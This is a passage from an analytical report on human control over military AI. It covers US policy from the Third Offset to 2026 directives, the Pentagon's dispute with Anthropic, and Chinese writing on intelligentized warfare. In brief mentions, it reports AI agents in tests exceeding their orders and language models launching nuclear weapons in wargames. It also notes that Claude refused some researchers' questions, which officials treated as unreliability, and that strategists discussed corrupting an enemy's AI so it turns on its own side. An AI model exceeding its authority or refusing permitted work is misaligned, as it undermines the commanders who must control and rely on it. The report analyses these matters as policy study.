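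None of the tests involved a weapon or a military network, and the agents' task was to attack, not defend. The rates therefore cannot predict how often a military system would exceed its orders. They have almost no bearing on a ship's gun that follows fixed rules, but they matter more for AI agents that plan operations or defend networks, since these may run on similar models. An agent that defends a whole military network may also need administrator rights, with which it could do serious damage without leaving the network.

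## How has US planning moved between human-machine teams and full autonomy?

American defence planners were debating how far to trust autonomous machines long before AI agents could break into networks. From 2014 they favoured teams in which machines support people, except against attacks too fast for a person to answer. By 2026 they were writing that the whole joint force might need fully autonomous systems.

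### The Third Offset

An offset strategy uses a technical lead to make up for an opponent's advantage, usually in numbers. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration relied on nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet army that outnumbered NATO's forces in Europe. After the Soviet Union built a comparable nuclear arsenal, Defense Secretary Harold Brown invested in guided weapons, stealth aircraft and long-range sensors in the 1970s so that a smaller force could destroy tank columns far behind the front. American forces demonstrated the effectiveness of this technology against Iraq in 1991.

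By 2014 China and Russia had long-range guided missiles too. In November of that year Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a search for a third offset, and his deputy, Robert Work, led it until he left office in 2017. Work expected the new lead to come from AI and autonomy. In a speech in December 2015 he described five building blocks:

1. Learning machines, which respond to cyberattacks, jamming or very fast missiles more quickly than a person could.
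2. Human-machine collaboration, in which software helps a person decide. Work's example was the F-35 fighter, whose computers combine data from many sensors and show the pilot the result.
3. Assisted human operations, such as wearable electronics that help a soldier in the field.
4. Human-machine combat teaming, in which crews fight alongside robots, as when an Apache helicopter works with a Gray Eagle drone.
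5. Networked autonomous weapons that keep working under jamming and cyberattack, such as a bomb that can find its target without satellite navigation.

Collaboration, assisted operations and combat teaming all pair people with machines. Learning machines and networked weapons could act without people, and Work wanted them for attacks at speeds no person can match and for times when the enemy has cut communications.

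Work had two reasons for putting teams at the centre, one about political systems and one from chess. He expected authoritarian governments to prefer full automation because they distrust their own people, and he pointed out that Soviet planners had wanted a fully automated system for finding and striking targets. American forces train junior soldiers to use their initiative, so he thought they would gain more from teams. He offered little evidence for this generalisation about political systems beyond the Soviet case.

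### What Work took from chess

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year, in León, Spain, Kasparov played a match of "advanced chess" against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, in which both players used computers. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. The León match ended 3–3, and Kasparov concluded that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

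In 2005 the website Playchess ran a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Grandmasters with powerful machines took part, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the programs to look deeply into the right positions. He thought a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player who used a machine badly.

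Players call such a team a centaur, after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. Work adopted the word and cited the 2005 result as a reason to expect teams to beat machines fighting alone.

One tournament was weak evidence, because a few games between strong entrants can go either way. The result also did not last. In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, had won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, and drawn the rest. That year, a program playing alone also won a large freestyle tournament. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult programs, nearly every game between leading players now ends in a draw, so the human partner has little to add.

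A human partner who improves a weak program's results can worsen a stronger program's, even if the partner's skill stays the same. Suppose a program makes 3 serious mistakes in a 60-move game. Its partner corrects a third of them but replaces 1 in 100 of its good moves with a serious mistake, so the team makes about 2.6 mistakes. If a later program averages only 0.3 mistakes a game, the same partner corrects 0.1 and adds about 0.6. The team then makes about 0.8 mistakes a game, more than the program would make alone.

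### How far chess resembles war

Supporters of full autonomy can use that later history against Work, arguing that if human partners became useless in chess within about twelve years, the same will happen in combat. The chess comparison has weaknesses that affect both sides of the argument.

Chess players see the whole board, follow rules that never change and agree on who has won, and a program can practise millions of games under exactly the conditions of the match. Commanders see only part of the battlefield, face opponents who lie about the rest, and cannot practise the war they are about to fight. In the calculation above, a chess player can find out whether the program makes 3 mistakes a game or 0.3, but a commander usually cannot measure a machine's error rate and so does not know whether a human partner would help. The commander usually cannot measure the partner's error rate either,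 and when information is unclear the partner may overrule the machine more often and be wrong more often in doing so.

Some military tasks are more like chess than others. A ship's computer defending against incoming missiles has radar data, a few possible responses and physics that engineers can simulate, and the crew probably adds little once the shooting starts. A drone searching for fighters in a village has no similarly well-defined problem to solve.

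Chess also cannot test the claim that the faster side wins, because players take turns and a program that finds its move in a second must still wait for its opponent. The freestyle players had a clock, but it left them minutes for a difficult position. The tournaments are therefore evidence about whether a team makes better decisions than a machine, but not about what a military loses by waiting for the team.

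Finally, chess differs from war in that losing a game kills nobody. Part of the reason for human approval in war is that someone must be accountable for the decision, and that reason would still hold if machines were proven to decide more accurately.

### The exception in Work's own words

Robert Work never ruled out full autonomy. In March 2016 he said at a Washington Post event that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber and electronic warfare. He also asked, without answering, what the country should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" and their machines turn out to decide faster, even if they decide badly.

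Work had raised two different exceptions. The exception for very fast attacks depends on the task. Like the automatic mode of the Phalanx gun, it covers a missile in flight and ends when the attack does. The exception for what a competitor does depends on the competitor's choices, so it could extend to any task the competitor automates, urgent or not. It also allows for copying a mistake, since Work imagined machines that were faster and worse.

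Senior officers at the time were firmer that humans should decide whether to kill. General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in 2017 he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life.

### Buying quickly and fighting quickly

Pentagon documents since 2023 have used "speed" to mean both the tempo of combat and how soon the armed forces buy, approve and field a system. Either can be fast while the other is slow. A navy could spend ten years buying an interceptor that fires in three seconds, and an army could install a planning assistant within a month but still have a colonel spend a day reading each plan. Fast enemy missiles are a reason to automate the interceptor, but if the enemy is buying systems quickly, that is a reason to speed up purchasing.

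| Plan or document | Speed that it mainly concerns | Effect on machine authority |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator, 2023 | Buying thousands of drones within two years | None |
| AI strategy memo, January 2026 | Installing new models within 30 days | None directly |
| Targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Shortening the time from detection to strike | Forecasts AI that starts actions itself |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Adopting commercial AI | Orders a new version of Directive 3000.09 |
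| Autonomous Warfare Command, September 2026 | Buying and organising drone forces | None stated |

Replicator was the first of these. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, to counter China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The earlier offsets had used technology to make up for having smaller forces, but Hicks wanted to use it to field more systems. According to press reports, hundreds rather than thousands had been delivered by the deadline.

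Replicator did not change what its systems could do without approval. They remained subject to Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

### The January 2026 memo

The change of tone came with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. In a strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, sent to its senior leaders on 9 January, Hegseth ordered it to become an "AI-first" force. He started seven projects. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.)

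Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that the risks of not moving fast enough "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, AI researchers' term for how well a system's behaviour matches what its makers and users want. The surrounding sentences are about adoption speed. He called for the department to treat cycle time and adoption rates as decisive, and told his AI office to measure how quickly it deploys new systems. The unclassified text does not authorise any weapon to fire without approval, but it has a classified annex.

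The memo still matters for combat because Hegseth applied the same rule to a chatbot for three million staff and to agents in the kill chain. Accepting more risk for the sake of speed may be sensible for office software, since a reader can correct a misleading summary from a badly aligned chatbot. It may be reckless for a weapon, since a badly aligned agent that helps choose targets can get people killed.

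Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he listed testing and certification among the things that can "block" fielding. A 30-day deadline limits what testers can find out. As a statistical rule of thumb, if a test produces no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3 divided by the number of trials, with 95 per cent confidence. A team that runs 20 realistic trials a day for 30 days completes 600, so even with no failures it can conclude only that the system fails less than once in 200 uses. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 would take 3,000 trials without a failure, or 150 days at the same pace.

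Testers can run far more trials in simulation, though a simulation leaves out whatever its designers did not think of. Hegseth's supporters can fairly reply that old models have faults too, and that if a new model makes half as many mistakes, using the old one for four extra months means more mistakes. That is a reason to change models quickly, but not to give the new model more authority than the old one had, and a shorter test is a reason to give it less. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that some Pentagon teams did not closely follow the department's own guidelines for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

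### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The revised targeting doctrine predicts that AI will shorten the time from detecting a target to shooting at it and "increase the tempo of operations", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. It describes current systems as ones in which a person initiates each action, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That change would move people from in the loop to on the loop. Completely autonomous systems, which are also forecast, would take people out of the loop.

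Official doctrine bases that forecast on the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI, the same two exceptions Work had raised a decade earlier. It puts both in a single sentence without specifying which would be enough to justify full autonomy. If speed alone is enough, the justification covers little beyond missile defence, but if adversaries' progress alone is enough, it could cover nearly any task.

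They also warned that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but they did not supply any. In an appendix on the history of automated targeting, they added that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever tool they use.

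The forecast comes from a chapter about the future and does not permit any weapon that earlier rules forbade. It is also hard to attribute to Hegseth's memo alone. A spokesperson for the Joint Staff, which advises the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Bloomberg that the changes came from a multiyear process that drew on exercises and wargames. Uniformed planners may therefore have reached their view of autonomy before Hegseth pressed for speed.

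### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also requires a review of the directive every year. This is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington research institute that wants the Pentagon to treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system.

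Trump did not specify how much human judgment the new version should require. It must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and it must fit a general policy that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action "as needed". A weapon with a person on the loop could meet that test, because the person watches and can step in. A drone cut off from its operator by jamming would have trouble meeting it, unless "as needed" allows an exception.

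The phrase "chain of command" could be meant to keep decisions with officers instead of machines, or with officers instead of companies. The first reading fits the memorandum's definition of the chain as a succession of individuals. In support of the second, Trump also ordered agencies in the memorandum to make sure that no supplier can disable or alter an AI system on which American forces depend.

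Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, feared that the Pentagon would use the rewrite to loosen the rules. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

The Pentagon either missed the deadline or met it without publishing the new directive. It may have kept the directive from the public, as it did with the April doctrine. The government had released no new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua that relays the Washington Post. None appears to be public as of early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest one available.

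In the same report, the Post wrote that American and Russian diplomats in Geneva removed several safeguards from a draft UN text on autonomous weapons in September, citing documents it had seen and three people with knowledge of the talks. One deleted clause required people to review targets chosen by an AI system before an attack. Others required the systems to work predictably and reliably. Some of these clauses resembled parts of the 2023 directive. The deletions hint at the direction of American policy, but they do not prove that the Pentagon has dropped the same rules at home, because diplomats often oppose treaty rules that their own government follows voluntarily.

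### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer will lead. He complained that the process behind the armed forces was not keeping up with changes in the pace of war, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He was referring mostly to purchasing. He called the planning effort Project Agincourt.

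The project builds on an office for unmanned systems that Hegseth had ordered to be set up by the start of July (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). Under his September memo, the office coordinates spending on autonomous systems, recommends how to divide money between the services and tests a new way of buying equipment. National Law Review described the command itself as still only a concept. The president can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

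According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the project's leaders wrote on 30 November that the command's mission had official approval. They aim to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January and to reach a first working capability by 1 October 2027. They also wrote that the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

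Those powers cover spending and organisation. The mission statement is about building cheap unmanned forces at scale and does not mention how many of their decisions need human approval. A command with thousands more drones would run short of operators sooner, and its leaders might then ask for wider machine authority, though nothing published so far shows that they have.

### What officials say about people in the loop

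When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The same day, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to speed up targeting, and Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, promised to keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision.

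These statements are clear, and no evidence has emerged that American forces now let modern AI choose targets by itself. But the official did not say which decisions count as critical. The Phalanx gun in automatic mode selects and fires at targets, so the claim is true only if "AI technologies" excludes older rule-based software. Both officials were also describing the present, while the doctrine's forecast is about the future.

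Within the department, Hegseth and Stanley also differ in emphasis. Hegseth told Stanley's office to accept more risk and measure its speed, while Stanley presents the resulting tools as help for people who still make the decisions. A commander could follow both by adopting a tool quickly and approving each strike with care. The two approaches would conflict if reviewing each strike made the department look slow by its new measurements.

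### The dispute with Anthropic

In his January memo, Hegseth also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. Anthropic, whose model Claude ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, objected to two uses, mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. His second argument would still apply if models became reliable enough.

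After negotiations broke down, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, which allows the Pentagon to bar its contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. The government's case was about dependability. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), officials offered evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. They also said that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation, saying it would breach the company's terms of use. They feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle.

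That is a serious military concern, because a commander cannot rely on a tool that might stop working for reasons outside his control. It is a weaker objection to a limit that both sides know in advance, because the commander can plan around it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic could manipulate its software, but dropped the claim that it could do so after delivery. The firm, which is critical of the designation, adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

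Neither side reportedly cited enemy speed as a reason for its position. They disagreed about scope, and about whether a supplier or the government should set it. The Pentagon can say without contradiction that people are always in the loop today and still refuse a contract that would forbid it to remove them later. Its refusal keeps open the choice that Work described in 2016. Anthropic's position would have ruled out that choice for its own model, but not for weapons built on other software.

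In August a federal court in California ruled that one of the two legal grounds for the designation was invalid and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on the other ground (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Two of the three judges held that the government needed only a reasonable fear of a security risk and did not have to show that Anthropic meant harm. They did not have to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

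Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials supported it in October. They argued that Hegseth had decided first and found reasons afterwards, and that companies would stop setting safeguards if doing so risked a blacklisting. On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Until the court rules otherwise, contractors who use Claude in Pentagon work risk having to remove it.

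## What do Chinese military writers expect from intelligentized warfare?

American planners who cite adversaries' advances in AI as a reason for autonomy are thinking mainly of China. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which AI is used throughout weapons, command and support. Chinese officers, engineers and academics have published thousands of articles on the subject, which American analysts read for clues about how much the PLA will let machines decide.

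### The third stage of Chinese modernisation

The PLA divides its modernisation into three overlapping stages. According to testimony from CNAS (2024), the Center for a New American Security, mechanization means fielding modern equipment, informatization means linking it through networks such as GPS, and intelligentization means adding AI, big data and other new technologies. For example, an army in the first stage buys modern guns. In the second, a drone sends the guns a target's position. In the third, software finds the target in the drone's pictures and recommends which gun should fire.

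Chinese officers were writing about intelligentized warfare long before their leaders adopted the term. Pang Hongliang, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University, published a book on it in the early 2000s, according to *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), a CNAS report on Chinese military AI. President Xi Jinping gave the term official standing in October 2017, when he told a Communist Party congress that the PLA should speed up military intelligentization. The government's 2019 defence white paper and its five-year plan for 2021–25 included the same aim, and at the next congress, in 2022, Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent forces.

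These documents set a direction but do not explain how to fight. Bresnick (2024) found in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and he thought its definitions were deliberately vague. Chai and Hsieh (2024), two researchers at a Taiwanese defence institute, thought in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* that the PLA might change its strategic guideline from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones. So seven years after Xi's speech, the guideline was still to win informatized wars.

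### What the writers imagine

Chinese doctrine treats modern war as a contest between whole systems, each made up of sensors, command posts, weapons and supply lines. A side can win by breaking the links between these parts without destroying them all. For instance, if it shoots down the aircraft that spot targets for a fleet, dozens of undamaged missiles lose much of their usefulness.

Some writers expect software to determine who wins that contest. In January 2019 the analyst Li Minghai wrote in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, that war was moving from a "clash of systems" to an "algorithm game", according to Jamestown Foundation's *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*. Li imagined a "digital staff" that would shift some decisions from humans to AI.

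Most descriptions of command are more modest. Iida (2022), a researcher at Japan's defence institute, reports in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* that PLA writers expect joint decision-making by AI and human officers to become the norm, with each making up for the other's weaknesses. They also expect drones to do most of the fighting while people move to the rear to settle strategy and direct campaigns. Kania thought the PLA might use swarms to overwhelm the defences of American aircraft carriers.

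Chinese military writers also expect attacks on the enemy's ability to understand and decide. CENJOWS (2019), an Indian military research centre, quotes a Chinese prediction that future operations will aim at "damaging or interfering with the cognition of the enemy". A force could do this with false radar tracks, faked videos or corrupted training data. Kania found that PLA strategists had discussed altering an opponent's AI so that it turned against its own side. An American system with broad standing authority would be a better target for such an attack than one that can only recommend, because a person would still have to accept a corrupted recommendation before it took effect.

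Some Chinese scholars doubt that AI creates a new kind of war. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, an article on AI and the form of war, Jia and Wang (2020) describe current AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules. They agree that it speeds up Boyd's loop and makes unmanned units cheaper, but they expect it to lead to informatized war fought with smarter units.

### The battlefield singularity

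Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College made the boldest prediction in an essay on how AI would change the rules of war, which the PLA's news site published on 18 March 2016. Three days earlier, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had finished its winning match against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. According to Kania, the match fascinated the PLA and led to high-level seminars.

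Chen applied to combat the futurists' idea of a "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence exceeds human understanding. In Kania's account, he expected AI to speed up decisions and operations until the human mind could not keep pace. Commanders would then have to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they would keep ultimate authority but not take part in each combat decision. Machines would become the main fighters, and people would remain as planners, administrators and commanders.

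Chen therefore did not predict that people would lose command. But commanders who could not keep pace would control the machines only through orders given beforehand and the power to end the operation, so the machines would in effect have standing authority. Kania's account of the essay includes no date for this change and no limits on how long the machines would act or what they could attack.

Kania brought the idea of a singularity to English readers in November 2017 and put it in her title. She wrote that "certain PLA thinkers" anticipated one, but her notes to that passage cite only Chen's essay. She herself thought the PLA might be less reluctant than the US military to take people out of the loop, though she doubted that it had a consensus on the question. She also thought it unlikely to move soon to full autonomy, because its leaders like to centralise control and see advantages in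 combining human and machine intelligence.

The phrase "battlefield singularity" spread more widely than the qualifications that came with it. Shephard Media's *China's AI revolution threatens US* said China's rise in AI could "effectively destroy the American military by 2030", but in Kania's report 2030 is the year by which China wants to lead the world in AI innovation. Paul Scharre, who wrote the report's preface, referred in CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) to "Chinese military academics" who speculated about a battlefield singularity. By 2025 the idea had become an American forecast. CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) advertised an interview about why "we are hurtling toward" it, although according to the interviewer's own summary, published by Rodriguez, Scharre said the shift will take decades.

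An essay like Chen's is weaker evidence of Chinese policy than doctrine, budgets, or whether fielded weapons wait for approval. In 2017, Kania found plenty of funding for AI projects but no formal PLA strategy for AI, and she described the PLA's thinking as still speculative and experimental.

### Writers who keep people in command

In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) studied 52 Chinese articles published between October 2017 and December 2020, three-quarters of them by outlets tied to the PLA. Most of the writers expected people to stay in command of autonomous systems, especially in matters of strategy, just as Chen expects commanders to keep the final say. A minority thought machines would eventually replace people completely because war would become too fast and complex.

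Most of the writers argued that people design, build and manage even the most advanced weapons, that war is an attempt to influence a human enemy, and that machines lack human creativity. Pollpeter and Kerrigan trace part of this view to the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide the outcome of wars. That makes it hard to know how much the writers were giving a military judgement and how much they were repeating what a Party army expects them to say.

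The same majority accepted that people would have only limited control over machines at the tactical level. Suppose a commander orders a group of drones to keep enemy boats out of a harbour until dawn, and the drones choose which boats to attack. A writer who insists on human command could approve of this because the commander chose the harbour, the kind of target and the deadline. Only the minority's position would let software decide whether to close the harbour. Keeping humans in command is therefore compatible with giving machines considerable standing authority, as it is in American statements.

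Pollpeter and Kerrigan also tested a common American suspicion, suggested by Kania, that AI might appeal to the PLA as a way around its poorly trained officers. PLA leaders have complained for years of the "five incapables", meaning that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. None of the 52 articles argued for using AI to make up for these failings. This is weak evidence against the suspicion, because an officer might hesitate to propose in print that software replace his colleagues' judgement.

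### Doubts about data, trust and testing

Chinese specialists have been frank about technical problems. Bresnick, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found that 59 discussed obstacles. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and people in China's defence industry wrote 16. They worried about collecting and managing military data, building good sensors, keeping communications working in a major war, and the PLA's weak standards for testing.

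Many also distrusted the AI itself, fearing that unreliable systems might start or escalate a war, kill civilians, attack friendly forces or fight badly. American critics raise largely the same objections. These fears are in tension with a warning by the US National Security Commission on AI, which Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote, that China may "not be constrained by the same rigorous testing and ethical code" as the United States. Five years after that warning, Hegseth treated testing as a possible obstacle in his memo.

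These doubts do not prove that the PLA will act cautiously. Bresnick did not claim that the writers he studied influence policy, and some of them may not know about the PLA's most advanced systems. He also treated their recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness, because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. This reading is reasonable, but some writers may only have been asking for research money.

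A more senior writer, Hu Xiaofeng, raised doubts in PLA Daily in January 2025. Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large computer wargame. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), known in English through an AI-assisted translation, he and Rong Ming asked whether commanders could give artificial general intelligence, or AI at a human level, the authority to fire. They wrote that refusing would greatly reduce its deterrent effect, but agreeing would let machines with no stake in human life decide who died.

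Rong and Hu concluded that AI must remain subject to human control, without saying whether a person should approve each shot or only supervise. The first half of their dilemma, that human approval is a competitive disadvantage, resembles the American argument for broader authority. According to the translator, the article's concern about losing control had no visible follow-up, and PLA writing moved on to practical matters such as installing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

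### What China would ban

China's diplomats have taken a position on autonomous weapons that sounds strict and restricts little. At UN talks in Geneva in April 2018 they said they wanted a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, and specified that it should cover use only. A state could therefore develop and stockpile the weapons. In a paper for the same talks, they listed five characteristics of the weapons they meant:

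1. The weapon carries enough force to kill.
2. No person intervenes or exercises control during the whole task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
5. It learns by itself and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

In 2022 they used a similar list to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and classed as "acceptable" those that people can suspend at any time and that comply with the laws of war.

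If a weapon must have all five characteristics, hardly any real weapon qualifies. The Harpy, which China bought from Israel in the 1990s, is autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, but it falls outside this definition because it attacks only radars and does not learn. A swarm that chose its own targets would also fall outside it if a person could stop the swarm. The definition would cover only unstoppable weapons that kill without distinction, which would already be unlawful under the laws of war and of little use to any army.

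China has reason to prefer a narrow definition because it is developing unmanned forces quickly. Its diplomats can reply that the United States has also resisted binding rules, and that inspectors would struggle to verify a ban on developing software. Pollpeter and Kerrigan conclude that China supports only limited arms control in this field, though they think Chinese writers' ethical worries leave room for talks. The two governments have agreed on a clearer rule for nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people must control any decision to use them.

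### What the PLA buys and displays

Purchasing records are better evidence of intentions than essays because someone has to pay for what the records describe. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied 2,857 contract awards for military AI from 2023 and 2024. Established defence companies were the leading contractors. In CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, McFaul says he was surprised by the "sheer ambition" of the range of contracts.

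In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of the PLA's published requests for proposals from the same two years. The PLA sought AI for every domain of war, including for supporting commanders' decisions, improving sensors and combining data. Other purchasing documents concern drone swarms that can identify and track targets and coordinate attacks.

A request for decision support implies that a person will decide, although that person might only confirm the software's choice. A request for a swarm that coordinates attacks implies that software will distribute the targets, but an operator might still have to release the weapons. The requests also show only what the PLA wanted, and some suppliers will have failed to deliver. The PLA presumably keeps its most sensitive purchases secret.

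Parades and exercises at least show equipment that exists. At an exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, PLA soldiers demonstrated a robot dog carrying a rifle. On 3 September 2025, the PLA paraded unmanned aircraft, unmanned ground vehicles and large underwater drones through Beijing. Spectators could not see what any of these machines are allowed to do without human approval. Kania (2020) had already warned in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* that outsiders struggle to judge how sophisticated weapons are when Chinese companies advertise them as "autonomous".

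Since the 2022 edition, the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on China's military have described a Chinese concept called multi-domain precision warfare. Under this concept, the PLA would use networks, big data and AI to quickly find weak points in the American military system, then strike them with forces from several services. This supports the claim that China wants a faster decision loop, but it doesn't establish who would approve the strikes.

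### How each side quotes the other

PLA thinking about AI draws heavily on American plans. Kania found that Chinese researchers had closely followed the Third Offset, borrowed the distinction between "in the loop" and "on the loop", and adopted American ideas about human-machine teams without always defining them. In 2016, Hu published an analysis of Deep Green, a DARPA programme to help commanders predict the results of their decisions. His 2025 article cites American research in which language models launched nuclear weapons during wargames.

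Chinese authors also present American plans as a reason to act. In *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, an article on the growing role of AI in US military strategy, the Shanghai scholars Liu and Li (2024) predicted that the American changes would push other states to respond, and they advised China to prepare.

American authors do the same with Chinese texts. For example, a Chinese officer reads about the Third Offset and writes that war will move faster than people can think. An American analyst quotes him to show what China expects, and an American planner cites those expectations as a reason for more autonomy. A Chinese scholar can then quote the planner. Each of them may honestly report what someone else wrote, but together they provide little independent evidence of what either military will do.

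The Chinese debate is partly independent of the American one, since Pang was writing about intelligentized war a decade before the Third Offset. But one opinion can look like many when writers repeat it, so an analyst who finds ten articles about a battlefield singularity needs to know whether the officers who wrote them reached that view separately or took it from Chen.

### What the texts cannot settle

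Chinese military writing is good evidence of which ideas interest the PLA and which doubts its editors will print. PLA Daily reviews articles for agreement with military and Party positions, so the opinions it prints are at least officially acceptable. Readers can learn little from this writing about how much authority a Chinese drone will have, because commanders set that authority in orders, rules of engagement and software settings that the PLA does not publish.

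China's system of command could make its leaders either more or less willing to delegate decisions to machines. Kania describes senior officers who distrust their subordinates and sometimes bypass several levels of command to control a single unit. Such officers might prefer a machine that does as programmed to a lieutenant who improvises, which is roughly what Robert Work expected of authoritarian governments. They might equally refuse to let a machine make decisions they would not leave to a lieutenant. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, suspects that centralised decision-making may even limit the PLA's use of AI that advises commanders.

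A third possibility is that the PLA will use AI to move decisions up the chain of command. A general whose software tracks every company could give orders that he once had to leave to a captain. The PLA would then make decisions faster without giving machines at the front any more authority. If an American commander responded by letting his drones choose their own targets, he would be giving them authority that the PLA had not given its own.

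The behavior of PLA drones in exercises when jamming cuts their links would be better evidence than the essays. If the drones turn back or attack only targets an operator has already chosen, their authority is narrow. If they keep searching for new targets, the PLA has begun to delegate the choice of target.

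## Does one side's automation force the other to widen its own?

Suppose an American commander learned that Chinese drones keep searching for new targets after jamming cuts their links. According to the argument for broader authority, he must let his own drones do the same. Whether that is true depends on whether he would lose more by holding back than through the accidents his drones might cause if he did not. A simple model of two rivals can compare these losses, using illustrative numbers that do not describe any real country.

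### A model with two rivals

Each side chooses narrow or wide authority for its machines without knowing what the other has chosen. Four quantities decide the result:

- *g* is the gain from being the only side to go wide.
- *l* is the loss to a side that stays narrow while a wide rival outpaces it.
- *a* is the cost of accidents caused by a side's own wide authority.
- *x* is the extra cost to each side when two wide systems meet, for instance if each treats the other's automatic reaction as an attack.

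The table gives the result for one side, and the same table applies to its rival.

| | Rival stays narrow | Rival goes wide |
|---|---|---|
| Stay narrow | 0 | −l |
| Go wide | g − a | −a − x |

If the rival gives its AI narrow authority, a side does better by widening its own AI's authority when g − a > 0, or g > a. If the rival gives its AI wide authority, the side does better by widening too when −a − x > −l, or l > a + x.

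The separate cost x follows an argument in Altmann and Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They feared that opposing swarms would set each other off over a false sign of attack, such as sunlight that software mistakes for a rocket flame. They added that this would not happen against an enemy without autonomous weapons.

### Three cases

In all three cases below, g is 3 and l is 5. Only the costs of accidents and interaction change.

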